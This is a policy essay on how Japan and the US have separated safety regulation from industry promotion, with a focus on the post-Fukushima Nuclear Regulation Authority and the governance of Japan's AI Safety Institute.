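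The deciding agency can ignore an adviser of this kind, and agencies are often reluctant to criticise each other in public. The adviser may also be too timid itself. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which had a similar position in relation to NISA, is an example. Biber's stronger version gives the second agency something close to a veto. Under the Endangered Species Act, the US Fish and Wildlife Service judges whether another agency's project threatens a species with extinction, and private citizens can go to court if the other agency ignores its judgement. This protects the neglected goal much better but leads to a great deal of litigation.

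### What "effective separation" requires

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member state to take "appropriate steps" to ensure "effective separation" between regulating nuclear energy and promoting it, and to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff.

The treaty does not define "effective". The article lets the two functions share a ministry, and it does not specify who should appoint the regulator's head or whether officials may move between the regulator and the promoting ministry. Of the six lines of control, it addresses only staff, money and expertise, and it requires only that the regulator have enough of each. A regulator could therefore meet the staffing requirement even if all its staff expected to return to the energy ministry.

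The treaty also has no enforcement body. Members report on their own compliance and question each other about the reports at review meetings, normally every three years. These reviews can embarrass a government whose arrangements are obviously poor. But Japan reported in 2001 that NISA met the standard, and the article's vague wording made that hard to refute. The article is more useful to domestic reformers, who can cite it as a principle, than to outsiders trying to judge whether a country complies.

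In the example of the official, Article 8 requires governments to assign responsibility for safety to someone with no other task, but it does not restrict how a minister rewards that person.

### Three American splits

The United States has separated safety regulation from industry promotion several times, usually after an accident or years of complaints. This timing makes the results hard to judge. Serious accidents are rare, so the safety record will probably improve in the few years after one whether or not the government splits the agency.

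The closest precedent for the Japanese reform is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both developed nuclear power and regulated it. From the 1960s, critics argued that its safety programmes were too weak to prevent a disaster or limit the harm from one (Carrigan 2012, *Structured to Fail*). In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and nuclear development to an energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The split was thorough because the new regulator was independent and sat outside any department.

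Four years after the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated, led by John Kemeny, concluded in 1979 that some of the old promotional outlook had survived in the new regulator. This is not very surprising, because much of the regulator's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. American regulation did become stricter afterwards, but the accident explains that at least as well as the splitting of the Atomic Energy Commission does. Orders for new reactors had also collapsed in the meantime, which left less to promote.

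The split has not permanently kept promotional goals out of the regulator. In 2024 Congress told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered it to set deadlines of at most 18 months for decisions on new reactors. There are respectable arguments for faster licensing, but because the time to a decision is easy to measure, a deadline can draw officials' effort away from safety, much as a duty to promote the industry can.

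The change at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was much smaller. It had been responsible since 1958 for both promoting civil aviation and keeping it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, and critics blamed the FAA's double role for lax supervision of the airline. That October Congress amended the law to remove the promotion of air commerce from the FAA's duties and make safety its highest priority.

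Congress left the FAA's structure alone. The legislators who negotiated the final text explained that they wanted to address a public perception of conflict and did not intend to change the agency's organisation or functions. They also left in some promotional language. In 2009 Biber still listed the FAA among agencies with conflicting goals, because the statute told its head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

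American airlines had far fewer fatal accidents in the two decades after 1996, but the new wording of the FAA's statute probably contributed little, because aircraft and training were improving and airlines had begun to share data on near misses. The new wording did not prevent the failures over the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the FAA had supervised Boeing far too weakly. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Changing a regulator's statute is not enough when the regulator relies on a manufacturer for its expertise.

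The third agency was the Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior. It leased areas of seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the proceeds from oil and gas, both offshore and on land. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the sea. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up the agency because its three missions conflicted.

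The Department of the Interior moved revenue collection to a separate office in October 2010. A year later it divided the remaining work between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing and development, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. Each of the three had its own staff and head, but all remained in the department, so one secretary was still responsible for both expanding offshore drilling and making it safe. Some critics wanted at least revenue collection moved to another department.

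In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not dealt with long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. These weaknesses were older than the bureau, so the finding does not mean that the split made matters worse. But they evidently had causes that reorganisation did not remove.

### Carrigan's study of conflicting mandates

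Three cases cannot show whether mixed agencies generally do worse. Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar at George Washington University, tested this on almost the whole US government in his 2012 dissertation, which he developed into a 2017 book. He calls agencies that regulate and also have other functions multiple-purpose regulators, and studies them using statistics, a long case study of the Minerals Management Service and a mathematical model.

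For the statistics, Carrigan used a rating scheme that the White House budget office ran from 2002 to 2008, in which its examiners scored federal programmes with the agencies' participation. He used only the marks for whether a programme achieved its goals, not those for planning and management. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and gave each agency an average score out of 100, weighted by the programmes' funding.

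The 38 multiple-purpose regulators averaged 47.9, compared with 56.2 for the 95 agencies with no regulatory work and 63.3 for the 11 that only regulated. To account for other possible causes of low scores, Carrigan controlled for the agencies' funding and political leanings. The multiple-purpose regulators still scored about 9.5 points lower, roughly a fifth of their average score. The gap was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department.

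This supports the usual complaint about agencies like NISA, but another of Carrigan's results does not fit it well. If multiple-purpose regulators sacrificed regulation to their other work, their regulatory programmes should have scored lower than their other programmes. The two scored almost the same, 49.0 and 48.2. Both seem to do worse when combined. The multitask model can also produce this result. In the first row of the table, where the rewards are equal, the official puts 0.67 into each task, while a specialist in either would put in 1. The average over 38 agencies may also hide some in which promotion did crowd out safety, since many of the other programmes gave grants or paid for research and promoted no industry.

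Carrigan also tested the most popular explanation, that staff with several missions become confused about what their agency is for. Government surveys from 2006 and 2008 had asked federal employees whether they agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals and priorities. At the multiple-purpose regulators, 29 per cent strongly agreed, compared with 32 per cent elsewhere. Accounting for this difference reduced the performance gap by only about 14 per cent, so most of the gap must have some other cause.

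Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or organisations. A ministry that both supports and inspects the same company faces this conflict. It would be less of a problem for an agency that regulated one industry and gave grants to another.

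The ratings measured only whether an agency met its goals, so a regulator with modest goals could do well. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, Carrigan did not set out to judge how strict or sensible anyone's rules were. The examiners worked for President George W. Bush, and programmes run by more conservative agencies scored better. The difference was about 11 points between agencies as far apart politically as the Departments of Labor and the Interior. That was larger than the effect Carrigan was looking for, although he controlled for agencies' politics.

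More importantly, governments do not combine functions at random. As Carrigan suggests, they may combine them where the work is complicated and closely connected, and such work might go badly under any arrangement. His figures therefore do not mean that splitting a typical multiple-purpose regulator would raise its performance by a fifth.

### When a split does not help

The Minerals Management Service is an example of Carrigan's point. The interior secretary James Watt created it in 1982 because a more divided arrangement had failed. The Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had collected oil revenue so badly that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. The survey shared offshore work with another bureau, and a congressional committee complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Watt put leasing and safety regulation together so that the two groups could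 coordinate, and gave revenue collection its own division so that it would not be neglected again.

After the oil spill, many critics argued that the agency had been lenient with drillers because more oil meant more revenue. Carrigan finds little support for this. The revenue and offshore divisions hardly worked together. In 2008 more than half of the agency's accounting and budget staff were in Colorado and almost none in Louisiana, where 69 per cent of the engineers and investigators worked. When Congress gave more money to revenue collection, the offshore division tended to get less. The offshore staff also made tax audits harder by not sharing production data they had received from oil and gas companies.

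From 1997 the agency could fund part of its offshore work from rents that oil companies paid on leases not yet producing oil. Critics also pointed to this arrangement, but an agency that wanted to protect the income would have been slow to approve drilling, and Congress fixed the amount in advance. Carrigan notes that the money helped to reverse years of cuts, and that by 2009 the regulatory budget had grown by 28 per cent in real terms.

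Some offshore inspectors did have improper ties to the industry. Investigators found that staff at an office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, tickets and hunting trips from drilling companies. One employee said that nearly all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns. Moving revenue collection to another agency would not have affected these friendships.

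The second conflict, between developing the seabed and regulating the drilling, is a better comparison for METI. Here Carrigan accepts that the structure was a risk, because the two groups worked closely together and one could easily dominate the other. But he thinks the agency favoured development mainly because presidents, Congress and the public wanted more domestic oil. In the years before the spill, politicians had generally praised the agency's work.

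Carrigan's argument is convincing on revenue collection but weaker on development. Political pressure and agency structure are largely compatible explanations. A president who wants more drilling can act more easily through an official responsible for both leasing and safety than through a safety regulator, who can answer that leasing is somebody else's job. Some of the agency's own scientists complained that it paid too little attention to their warnings about environmental risks when it decided which areas to lease. The multitask model predicts this kind of neglect regardless of who set the rewards.

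Still, the case shows that splitting achieves little if the conflicting groups already work apart, as the revenue and offshore staff did. Splitting can also do harm if the groups need each other's information, because a new boundary makes sharing harder. In Carrigan's mathematical model, which he also published as *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), combining two missions leaves staff less sure of their priorities but can still be the better choice when the work behind the missions needs coordination.

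Splitting an agency also protects safety work less than hoped when the pressure comes from above and both new bodies report to the same person. The Minerals Management Service is the clearest example, since its safety staff moved to a new bureau but still reported to the Secretary of the Interior. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not report to a secretary and was better protected, but a president and Congress could still give it new priorities fifty years after it was created.

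Carrigan's work therefore suggests looking at officials' daily tasks before mission statements. Conflicting mandates can plausibly cause failure when the same officials, or officials under the same superior, have to both help and restrain the same companies, and that superior notices the help more than the restraint. Whether separating promotion from regulation is worthwhile then depends on how much the two groups of officials need from each other. A nuclear safety inspector needs a lot of information from the plant's operator, but much less from the officials who plan how many plants the country should have.

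## What the 2012 reform put between the nuclear regulator and METI

In June 2012, shortly before NAIIC reported, Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the *Act on the Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority*, which created the NRA (English version in Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012). According to the Act's first article, the reform was meant to address the problems that arise when one government organisation both promotes and regulates nuclear energy.

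Taking the regulator out of METI was the simplest part of the reform. The NRA still needed NISA's staff, a budget and information from the utilities, so the law and the NRA's own rules added separate protections for most of the six lines of control.

### Decisions that no minister signs

Japanese law has two main kinds of commission. Those set up under Article 8 of the National Government Organization Act, such as the old Nuclear Safety Commission, advise ministers. Article 3 commissions hold legal powers themselves. The NRA is one of these, which protects it against the sixth line of control, over publication and decisions.

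A utility that wants to restart a reactor applies to the NRA. The NRA's secretariat examines the application, and the chairman and four commissioners decide by majority vote, with the chairman breaking a tie. The commission issues the licence or refusal in its own name. The head of the secretariat takes orders from the chairman. The NRA can issue its own regulations, make formal recommendations to other ministries on nuclear safety, and ask them to report what they did in response.

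The government's original bill would have created an agency inside the Environment Ministry, according to Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, a follow-up to the private inquiry that Funabashi led. The Liberal Democratic Party and its ally Komeito, then in opposition, objected that the environment minister could give such an agency orders. They proposed a commission instead, and the government accepted. The party that had governed Japan for most of the nuclear era thus secured the strongest legal protection in the new system. The law lets the prime minister give instructions to almost everyone involved in a nuclear emergency, but this power does not cover the NRA's technical judgements.

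The Diet can always change the law, and ministers can still influence the commission through its secretariat. The five commissioners cannot check all the work of a thousand staff, so anyone who influences the officials drafting a proposal can affect it before the commissioners vote.

The NRA belongs administratively to the Environment Ministry, which does not run energy policy, so METI no longer has a role in the NRA's budget or administration. The NRA's offices are also in Roppongi, away from almost all other government agencies, according to The Monkey Cage's *Post-Fukushima Nuclear Politics in Japan, Part 2* (2013). But the Environment Ministry has its own reason to want reactors running. After 2000, nuclear power gained a second justification in Japan as a way to limit global warming, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Trustworthiness of Nuclear Energy Questioned* (2021). An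 environment minister who has to cut emissions may therefore hope for quick restarts, but cannot order them because the NRA is an Article 3 commission. The law required the government to consider within three years whether an independent commission under the Cabinet Office would be better, but ten years later the NRA was still under the Environment Ministry.

The law only weakly protects the Nuclear Regulation Authority's (NRA's) budget. Its supplementary provisions require the government to secure funds for staff and equipment and to account for them separately, but they set no minimum and give the NRA no income of its own. A government that wanted a less thorough regulator could legally hold the NRA's budget down for several years.

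### Choosing and removing the commissioners

The prime minister appoints the chairman and commissioners with the consent of both houses of the Diet. Their terms last five years, far longer than NISA's directors-general usually served. The first four commissioners received terms of two or three years so that their posts would not all fall vacant at once.

The prime minister cannot easily remove an NRA member early, and being too strict with a utility is not a ground for dismissal. The prime minister must dismiss a member who takes a job with a nuclear operator, receives a prison sentence or goes bankrupt. In any other case, the prime minister must find that the member is too ill to work, has broken an official duty or has behaved improperly, then hear the NRA's opinion and obtain the consent of both houses of the Diet.

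A government can get round this by waiting for members' terms to end. If it has a majority in both houses, it can then replace them with more sympathetic people. Members may also serve more than one term, so a commissioner who wants another has a reason not to annoy the government. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whose demands on earthquake safety were unpopular with the utilities, left in September 2014 at the end of his two-year term. His departure does not prove that the government was punishing him, but if it was, it would not have needed to dismiss him.

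The rule on consent had an exception that let the prime minister appoint the first members without the Diet during a declared nuclear emergency, and the Fukushima emergency was still in force. Yurman noted at the time that the NRA started work with five members whom the Diet had not approved. Until both houses consented in February 2013, the members made decisions about the country's reactors knowing that they could lose their posts if either house voted against them.

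The law also bars anyone who runs or works for a nuclear operator or an operators' association from serving on the commission, which protects the NRA from capture by the industry more than from METI. But the law does not mention past jobs, so a utility executive could resign one day and join the commission the next. In July 2012 the government tried to close this gap with a guideline excluding anyone who in the previous three years had worked for a nuclear company or received more than a modest sum from one. Later governments were not bound by it, and in 2014 a new government did not apply the guideline when it appointed Satoru Tanaka, a nuclear engineering professor who had recently received industry money.

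The law separately requires the NRA to adopt and publish a code that covers research donations commissioners have received from nuclear operators and restricts new ones while they are in office. Outsiders can then judge whether a commissioner is too close to a company, but a large past donation does not disqualify anyone.

### The no-return rule

METI had routinely rotated its officials through NISA. The no-return rule forbids NRA staff to transfer to government organisations that promote nuclear power. It is meant to change officials' career expectations, since an official who can never go back to METI's energy offices has much less to gain from pleasing them.

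The government first planned to apply the rule to only seven senior officials out of 485, Sekine reported in the Asahi Shimbun article *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency*. That would have made the rule almost meaningless, but the law as passed covers all the secretariat's officials. For the first five years, until September 2017, it allowed exceptions on "unavoidable grounds", taking into account an official's motivation and ability. This was reasonable, because the NRA had to take over NISA's staff and some of them had never wanted a career in nuclear safety.

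The rule does not stop METI officials from joining the NRA and rising to the top. In July 2022, people who had begun their careers in METI or its predecessor held the three most senior posts in the secretariat. Unlike the officials who had passed through NISA, they had spent years on nuclear safety, and the rule kept them from returning to promote nuclear power. But they could still easily call former colleagues in METI.

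Official statistics give little indication of how many of the regulator's managers came from METI. According to the secretariat's staffing figures for October 2025, it had 58 managers, eight of whom were on postings from other ministries, and two of its own managers were working elsewhere. The figures do not name the ministries, and they leave out anyone who moved from METI permanently, as the no-return rule encouraged staff to do.

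The law also leaves unclear whether an "organization" that promotes nuclear power means all of METI or only its energy offices. Officials who retire or resign face restrictions on any new job that might make the public doubt their fairness, but the law does not define which jobs those are.

The rule also does not apply to people on loan from companies. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a group critical of nuclear power, found in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) that the NRA was taking in many more people from the private sector than in 2012. Some came from regulated companies or their subcontractors and worked in the licensing departments and regional offices. They may not deal with matters concerning their own employer or hold a post in which they might approve its applications. CNIC accepts that they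 are not a particularly large share of the NRA's 1,064 staff. Still, an engineer on loan from one utility may be examining another utility's reactor, and a strict ruling could soon apply to the engineer's own employer too.

### A single safety body with its own engineers

The reform also moved safety and security work from several government bodies into the NRA. According to a chart by the NRA's secretariat (原子力規制庁), NISA had regulated power reactors, the science ministry had handled research reactors, and Japan's Atomic Energy Commission had coordinated nuclear security. The reform abolished both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission.

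This protects the NRA's mandate, because no ministry that promotes nuclear power keeps any part of safety regulation to run in its own interest. The NRA's only mission is safety, whereas NISA's director-general had also dealt with gas water heaters. The Diet also removed the planned promotion of nuclear power from the aims of the main reactor law. But METI still decides how much nuclear electricity Japan should try to produce. The NRA writes only the technical guidelines for evacuation plans, and a council chaired by the prime minister approves the plans.

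The same package of laws introduced backfitting, which applies new safety standards to reactors that already have a licence. If a reactor falls short, the NRA can order the operator to modify it or shut it down, and can cancel the licence if the operator refuses. NISA had lacked this power and had needed TEPCO's cooperation for the earthquake back-check. Without backfitting, the NRA would have been independent of METI but in the same weak legal position as NISA.

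Many of the government's nuclear engineers had worked outside NISA, in a technical support organisation called the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES). The 2012 law required the government to abolish JNES as soon as possible and move its staff into the NRA's secretariat, which the government did in March 2014. This addresses the fifth line of control, expertise and information, because the officials who write the rules now work in the same organisation as the people who can check a utility's calculations. The law also called for better pay for qualified staff, training facilities and more postings abroad, all of which NISA's officials had needed.

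Even after the merger, the NRA relies on utilities for data. They survey the ground under their plants and calculate how strongly it might shake. An engineer on the NRA's staff can find a mistake in those calculations, but may not notice that a company has left out unfavorable results.

### Published records of meetings

NISA had kept no records of its discussions with TEPCO about tsunamis. The 2012 law requires "thorough disclosure" of the information the NRA holds. Under the rule the NRA adopted to carry this out, it normally publishes minutes of its meetings with operators, and sometimes videos. The Cabinet Office's *FY2019 Summary of Countermeasures for the Accident*, one of the government's yearly replies to NAIIC, lists the NRA's rules for interviews with regulated companies among its reforms.

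A utility can still ask for a weaker rule, but its request is now likely to become public. According to Asia Pacific Initiative, operators worried about saying something careless on the record, and some found it hard to argue with a regulator that could keep their reactors closed. Publishing meetings could therefore do harm if it makes engineers on both sides less willing to admit uncertainty.

The practice was designed mainly for meetings with regulated companies, and METI is not one. Matsukubo (2023), of CNIC, gives a timeline of METI's effort to let reactors run for longer, a change the Diet made in 2023. The secretariat and METI began meeting and telephoning about the change on 28 July 2022, two months before the commissioners asked the secretariat, on 28 September, to arrange a hearing with METI. In December CNIC published an internal secretariat document, and the secretariat then admitted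 the discussions.

In January 2023 a secretariat official collected METI papers from a METI official at Kasumigaseki station in Tokyo. According to Matsukubo, the secretariat had thrown away its own copies because they had handwritten notes on them. CNIC campaigns against nuclear power, but its timeline is specific and the secretariat confirmed that the discussions took place. The discussions show that officials from the two organisations could work on a shared policy for two months before the commissioners took it up in public, though they do not prove that METI dictated the outcome.

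### What the designers had asked for

Two groups had said what they wanted from the new regulator. The first was the government's Advisory Committee for Prevention of Nuclear Accident, whose eleven members included nuclear engineers, the head of a renewable energy institute and the governor of Shizuoka, where the Hamaoka nuclear plant stands. The second was NAIIC. Its recommendations came too late to shape the original law, but the law required the government to consider its report in the three-year review.

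| | Advisory committee | NAIIC | Law and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Free from pressure, especially from bodies that promote or use nuclear power | Independent of the rest of government, operators and politics | Commission decides in its own name |
| Members | Diet approves members of a separate watchdog | Diet makes the final choice after outside advice | Prime minister chooses and Diet consents |
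| Return to promoting ministries | No specific rule | Forbidden without exception | Forbidden, with exceptions until 2017 |
| Budget | Regulator responsible for its own | No specific rule | Part of the Environment Ministry's |
| Meetings | Regular public announcements | Minutes of talks with operators, promoting bodies and politicians | Minutes mainly of talks with operators |
| Outside supervision | Watchdog that can guide the minister and the regulator | Permanent Diet committee with expert advisers | Annual report to the Diet |

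The law largely met the demands for separation, but its biggest omission was outside supervision. The advisory committee had wanted an agency to regulate and a second body, the Nuclear Safety Investigation Committee, to check whether the agency was effective and protect its independence. The Diet instead made the regulator itself a commission and dropped the second body. This gave the regulator's decision-makers more protection but left nobody responsible for judging their work.

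NAIIC wanted the Diet to supervise the regulator through a permanent committee, advised by independent experts, that would question the regulator regularly. Both houses set up special committees on nuclear power in 2013, but Asia Pacific Initiative concluded that neither had the expertise to check the regulator. Tsuyoshi Shiina, a lawyer on NAIIC's staff, wanted stronger oversight for two reasons. The NRA is still part of the executive, even if no minister controls it, so he thought the legislature should watch it. He also argued that only a supervisor with similar expertise can tell whether the regulator's technical arguments are sound.

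The government must report every year on what it has done about NAIIC's recommendations. The report does not cover the recommendation that the Diet supervise the regulator, because that was addressed to the Diet. Only the Diet can set up this supervision, and it has not done so.

A powerful Diet committee that could summon the NRA's chairman every month could pressure the regulator as easily as protect it. The governing party's members would normally control the committee, and for most of the NRA's existence that party has wanted reactors to restart. Independent experts would reduce this risk only if the politicians did not choose them for their opinions.

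### How the safeguards have held

The most favourable assessment of the NRA comes from Florentine Koppenborg, a political scientist at the Technical University of Munich, who argues in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance* (2023) that the NRA resisted capture by the industry. The utilities had helped to shape the rules before the accident, but afterwards the regulator imposed them, and the utilities had to pay for expensive safety work. According to a summary of the book, the NRA refused to back down even when the political mood shifted.

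The change is clear in emergency planning. In 2006, when the Nuclear Safety Commission was revising its guidelines, NISA objected to a zone for early precautions around each plant because it might alarm residents. In October 2012, a month after it opened, the NRA adopted such a zone, reaching about 5 kilometres from each plant, and a second reaching about 30 kilometres. This brought many more communities into accident planning, and Koppenborg counts it among the reforms that raised the cost of nuclear power.

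The conference paper *Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority* uses documents and interviews in Japanese and English to examine why the NRA could act this way. It rates the NRA rather high on four kinds of formal independence: regulatory powers, control over its own management, distance from politicians and public accountability. But it attributes much of the NRA's independence in practice to its in-house expertise and its distance from the rest of the bureaucracy. If so, absorbing JNES and its engineers may have mattered as much as the rules on appointments. The paper traces a single case in detail, so it cannot show how the NRA would have behaved without those engineers.

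The NRA's enforcement of a deadline for new control facilities shows how it differs from NISA. After the accident, each plant had to build a separate facility from which staff could control a reactor if terrorists attacked the main one. Operators had five years, and several asked for more time as the deadline approached, but the NRA refused in 2019. Kyushu Electric had to shut both reactors at its Sendai plant in 2020 because the facilities were not ready. Eiji Hiraoka, NISA's deputy head at the time of the accident, told Asia Pacific Initiative that the utilities still seemed to believe a regulator would give in if they lobbied enough. He thought the NRA had feared a repeat of the delays in the back-check.

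The NRA also used its backfitting power on Kansai Electric. Research the NRA had commissioned showed that an ancient eruption of the Daisen volcano had dropped more ash than the company had assumed. The NRA made the company apply again for three plants that had already passed their safety reviews, but let the reactors keep running in the meantime. NISA could have asked for the same work, but would have had to rely on the company to agree.

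Asia Pacific Initiative is less impressed than Koppenborg, mainly because it asks about the regulator's habits. It accepts that the institutions changed but thinks the habits largely did not. Inspectors concentrated on visible, measurable details. In one case they wanted fire engines and power supply trucks chained down so they would not tip over in an earthquake. An executive at a power company complained that nobody had tested how this would work over the whole course of an accident, when workers might lose time removing the chains. The executive had an interest in lighter rules, but the objection is sensible, and a regulator can demand the wrong things even when it is independent of METI and the utilities.

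The NRA's clearest decision against a utility concerns reactor 2 at Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan coast. Its owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, applied to restart it in 2015. The NRA suspended its review after discovering that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its documents. In November 2024 it rejected the application because the company could not rule out an active fault under the reactor building. This was the NRA's first refusal of a restart under the new rules, and it came while the government was trying to bring more reactors back into service. That is good evidence that neither METI nor the company could dictate the result.

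The Hamaoka case in 2026 is less flattering. Chubu Electric had applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors there, in an area where geologists expect a very large earthquake. The company had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face, and it told the NRA that it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves and chosen the one closest to the average. But its staff had picked the set they wanted and then selected 19 others to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). A committee of outside lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

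Workers had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). In September 2026 Chubu Electric said it would withdraw both applications, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. The committee's findings do not suggest that METI or anyone at the NRA helped the company. The NRA's independence did not protect it from false data, because Chubu Electric produced the calculations and controlled what the examiners saw.

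This gives more weight to a complaint by Mitsuta (2026), of the environmental group FoE Japan, that the NRA trusts operators too readily. She cites the ageing reactor 1 at Takahama, where the NRA accepted an assessment of the reactor vessel without checking the original data. She also says that the NRA meets the industry's association repeatedly but never meets critical experts or citizens' groups. Her other complaint is that it has recently moved towards giving operators more time to build their anti-terrorism facilities. FoE Japan opposes nuclear power, and there can be good technical reasons for longer deadlines. But if she is right about the meetings, publishing the minutes does not make up for hearing mostly one side.

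### What the first leaders added

The 2012 law let the NRA refuse a licence without a minister's approval, apply new standards to old reactors and keep its staff from returning to METI's energy offices. Even a determined director-general of NISA could not have done these things. However, much of the NRA's early reputation came from how its first leaders used these powers.

The NRA's first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, came from the nuclear establishment and had been vice-chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The law's bars on industry ties did not exclude him, nor did they guarantee that he would be strict. Goshi Hosono, a politician involved in the selection, recalled that it had been hard to find someone who knew the subject and was independent of politics and the industry. Soon after taking office, Tanaka announced that no closed reactor would restart until the NRA had written and applied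 its own safety rules. He later said he had been ready to tell members of the Diet where he disagreed when they summoned him.

Tanaka and the first head of the secretariat, Katsuhiko Ikeda, also tried to change the staff's attitudes. Masaya Yasui, who later ran the secretariat, writes in an essay for the Environment Ministry's fifty-year history that they wanted officials unlike those of either the old regulators or the ordinary policy ministries. Within months the NRA had published a statement of principles that put independent decision-making first. The law required disclosure only in general terms, so the detailed practice of publishing minutes and videos also came in large part from their choices.

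The NRA stayed independent of the utilities after Tanaka left in 2017, which suggests that this independence did not depend mainly on him. It refused to extend the anti-terrorism deadline under his successor, Toyoshi Fuketa, and made the Tsuruga decision under its third chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka. Its distance from METI seems less secure. The no-return rule kept officials from going back to the ministry, but whether the secretariat talked privately with METI depended on the leaders' habits, and the two held private talks in 2022.

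The accident is a third explanation, and the hardest to separate from the other two. Asia Pacific Initiative quotes George Apostolakis, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as saying at a 2019 symposium that the NRA's rules were so strict because it had to prove its independence to a public that had turned against nuclear power. Any regulator that opened in September 2012 would have felt some of that pressure, even one inside METI. But a regulator inside METI would still have needed the minister's approval to respond by refusing a licence.

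## Where Japan's AI Safety Institute sits and who controls it

METI launched J-AISI in February 2024, two months after Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for an institute and more than eleven years after METI stopped regulating nuclear safety. The Diet had written a detailed law to keep the NRA independent of METI, but J-AISI has no founding law. The government placed it inside an existing agency and involved other ministries. In their annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), J-AISI's staff call it a "virtual organisation" and mention having to work under several sets of rules on handling information.

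### IPA and the council of ministries

J-AISI's secretariat is in IPA, a public agency best known in Japan for its national examinations for IT engineers and its warnings about software vulnerabilities. IPA's English name has been Innovation Platform Agency since June 2026. METI and the Digital Agency oversee IPA (J-AISI, 2026).

IPA belongs to a class of Japanese public bodies that do a ministry's practical work with some independence from it. The responsible minister appoints the president, sets the agency's goals for several years at a time and judges whether it has met them. J-AISI is more separate from METI than NISA was, because its secretariat works inside an agency with its own president, accounts and staff. A METI official who wanted J-AISI to drop a project would normally have to go through IPA. But the added separation is small, because IPA's president depends on METI for the appointment,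 the agency's goals and much of its funding.

A council of twelve ministries and agencies works out the government's general approach to AI safety. It is led by the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across the government. J-AISI's director chairs a lower committee that deals with the institute's own projects. METI does not formally set J-AISI's policy, and has to share the institute in a way it never had to share NISA. The council includes the defence ministry, the police and the National Cybersecurity Office, which all have reasons to want dangerous capabilities found early.

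The council's members are heads of bureaus, though, and are unlikely to follow individual tests. METI plans at least some of the spending programmes and IPA signs the contracts, so the ministry probably has more influence on everyday matters than its one seat suggests. Sharing control also makes J-AISI slower. Its staff complain in the annual report that the many layers of governance make it hard to react quickly, in a field where companies replace their products every few months.

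The Liberal Democratic Party, which leads the government, proposed in December 2025 that the Cabinet Office oversee J-AISI's work jointly with METI. The Cabinet Office took up the idea in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), its April draft plan for strengthening the institute. It noted that joint oversight would need a change in the law and said it would study the question by the end of spring. J-AISI's July presentation still lists only METI and the Digital Agency as overseers, so the change had not happened by then.

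Joint oversight would weaken METI's control over J-AISI's funding, but it would do less to separate safety from promotion. The Cabinet Office has its own AI policy office, and the government's AI plan, adopted in December 2025, is largely about getting Japanese companies and public bodies to use more AI.

### A director with a second job

Akiko Murakami has led J-AISI since it opened. She joined IBM Japan's research laboratory in 1999 and moved to the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021. She stayed at Sompo when she became head of J-AISI, and in 2025 she became chief data officer of the Sompo group.

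METI's control over appointments gives it less influence over Murakami than it had over the heads of NISA. A NISA director-general was a senior civil servant whose next job might be elsewhere in the ministry, but Murakami already has a good job that METI did not give her. She has also stayed longer than most of NISA's heads did. However, no law fixes her term or limits the grounds for replacing her, so she has none of the formal protection that the NRA's commissioners have.

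Her second job is more of a problem for J-AISI's independence from industry. Sompo does not compete with the companies that build the most advanced models, so the conflict is milder than it would be for an executive of an AI developer. But insurers are heavy users of AI, and J-AISI writes guidance for companies that use it. Its handbook for chief AI officers, for example, is meant to help them earn the best return on AI as well as control the risks. An executive at a large insurer could easily undervalue a stricter rule because she knew what it would cost her company, though there is no sign that this has happened.

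### Thirty people and thirteen secondments

J-AISI had 31 staff according to the Cabinet Office's April plan, some of whom also worked at IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute. The annual report, finished a week earlier, gives about 30, including part-time staff. These seem to be the latest published figures. J-AISI's July presentation shows three teams instead of the six listed in the annual report, so J-AISI reorganised in the meantime, but the presentation names only five senior managers and gives no staff total.

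The April plan sets much higher targets of 60 people in the financial year to March 2027 and 100 by March 2029. In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had asked for J-AISI to grow to 200, to match the British institute, but she didn't set a date.

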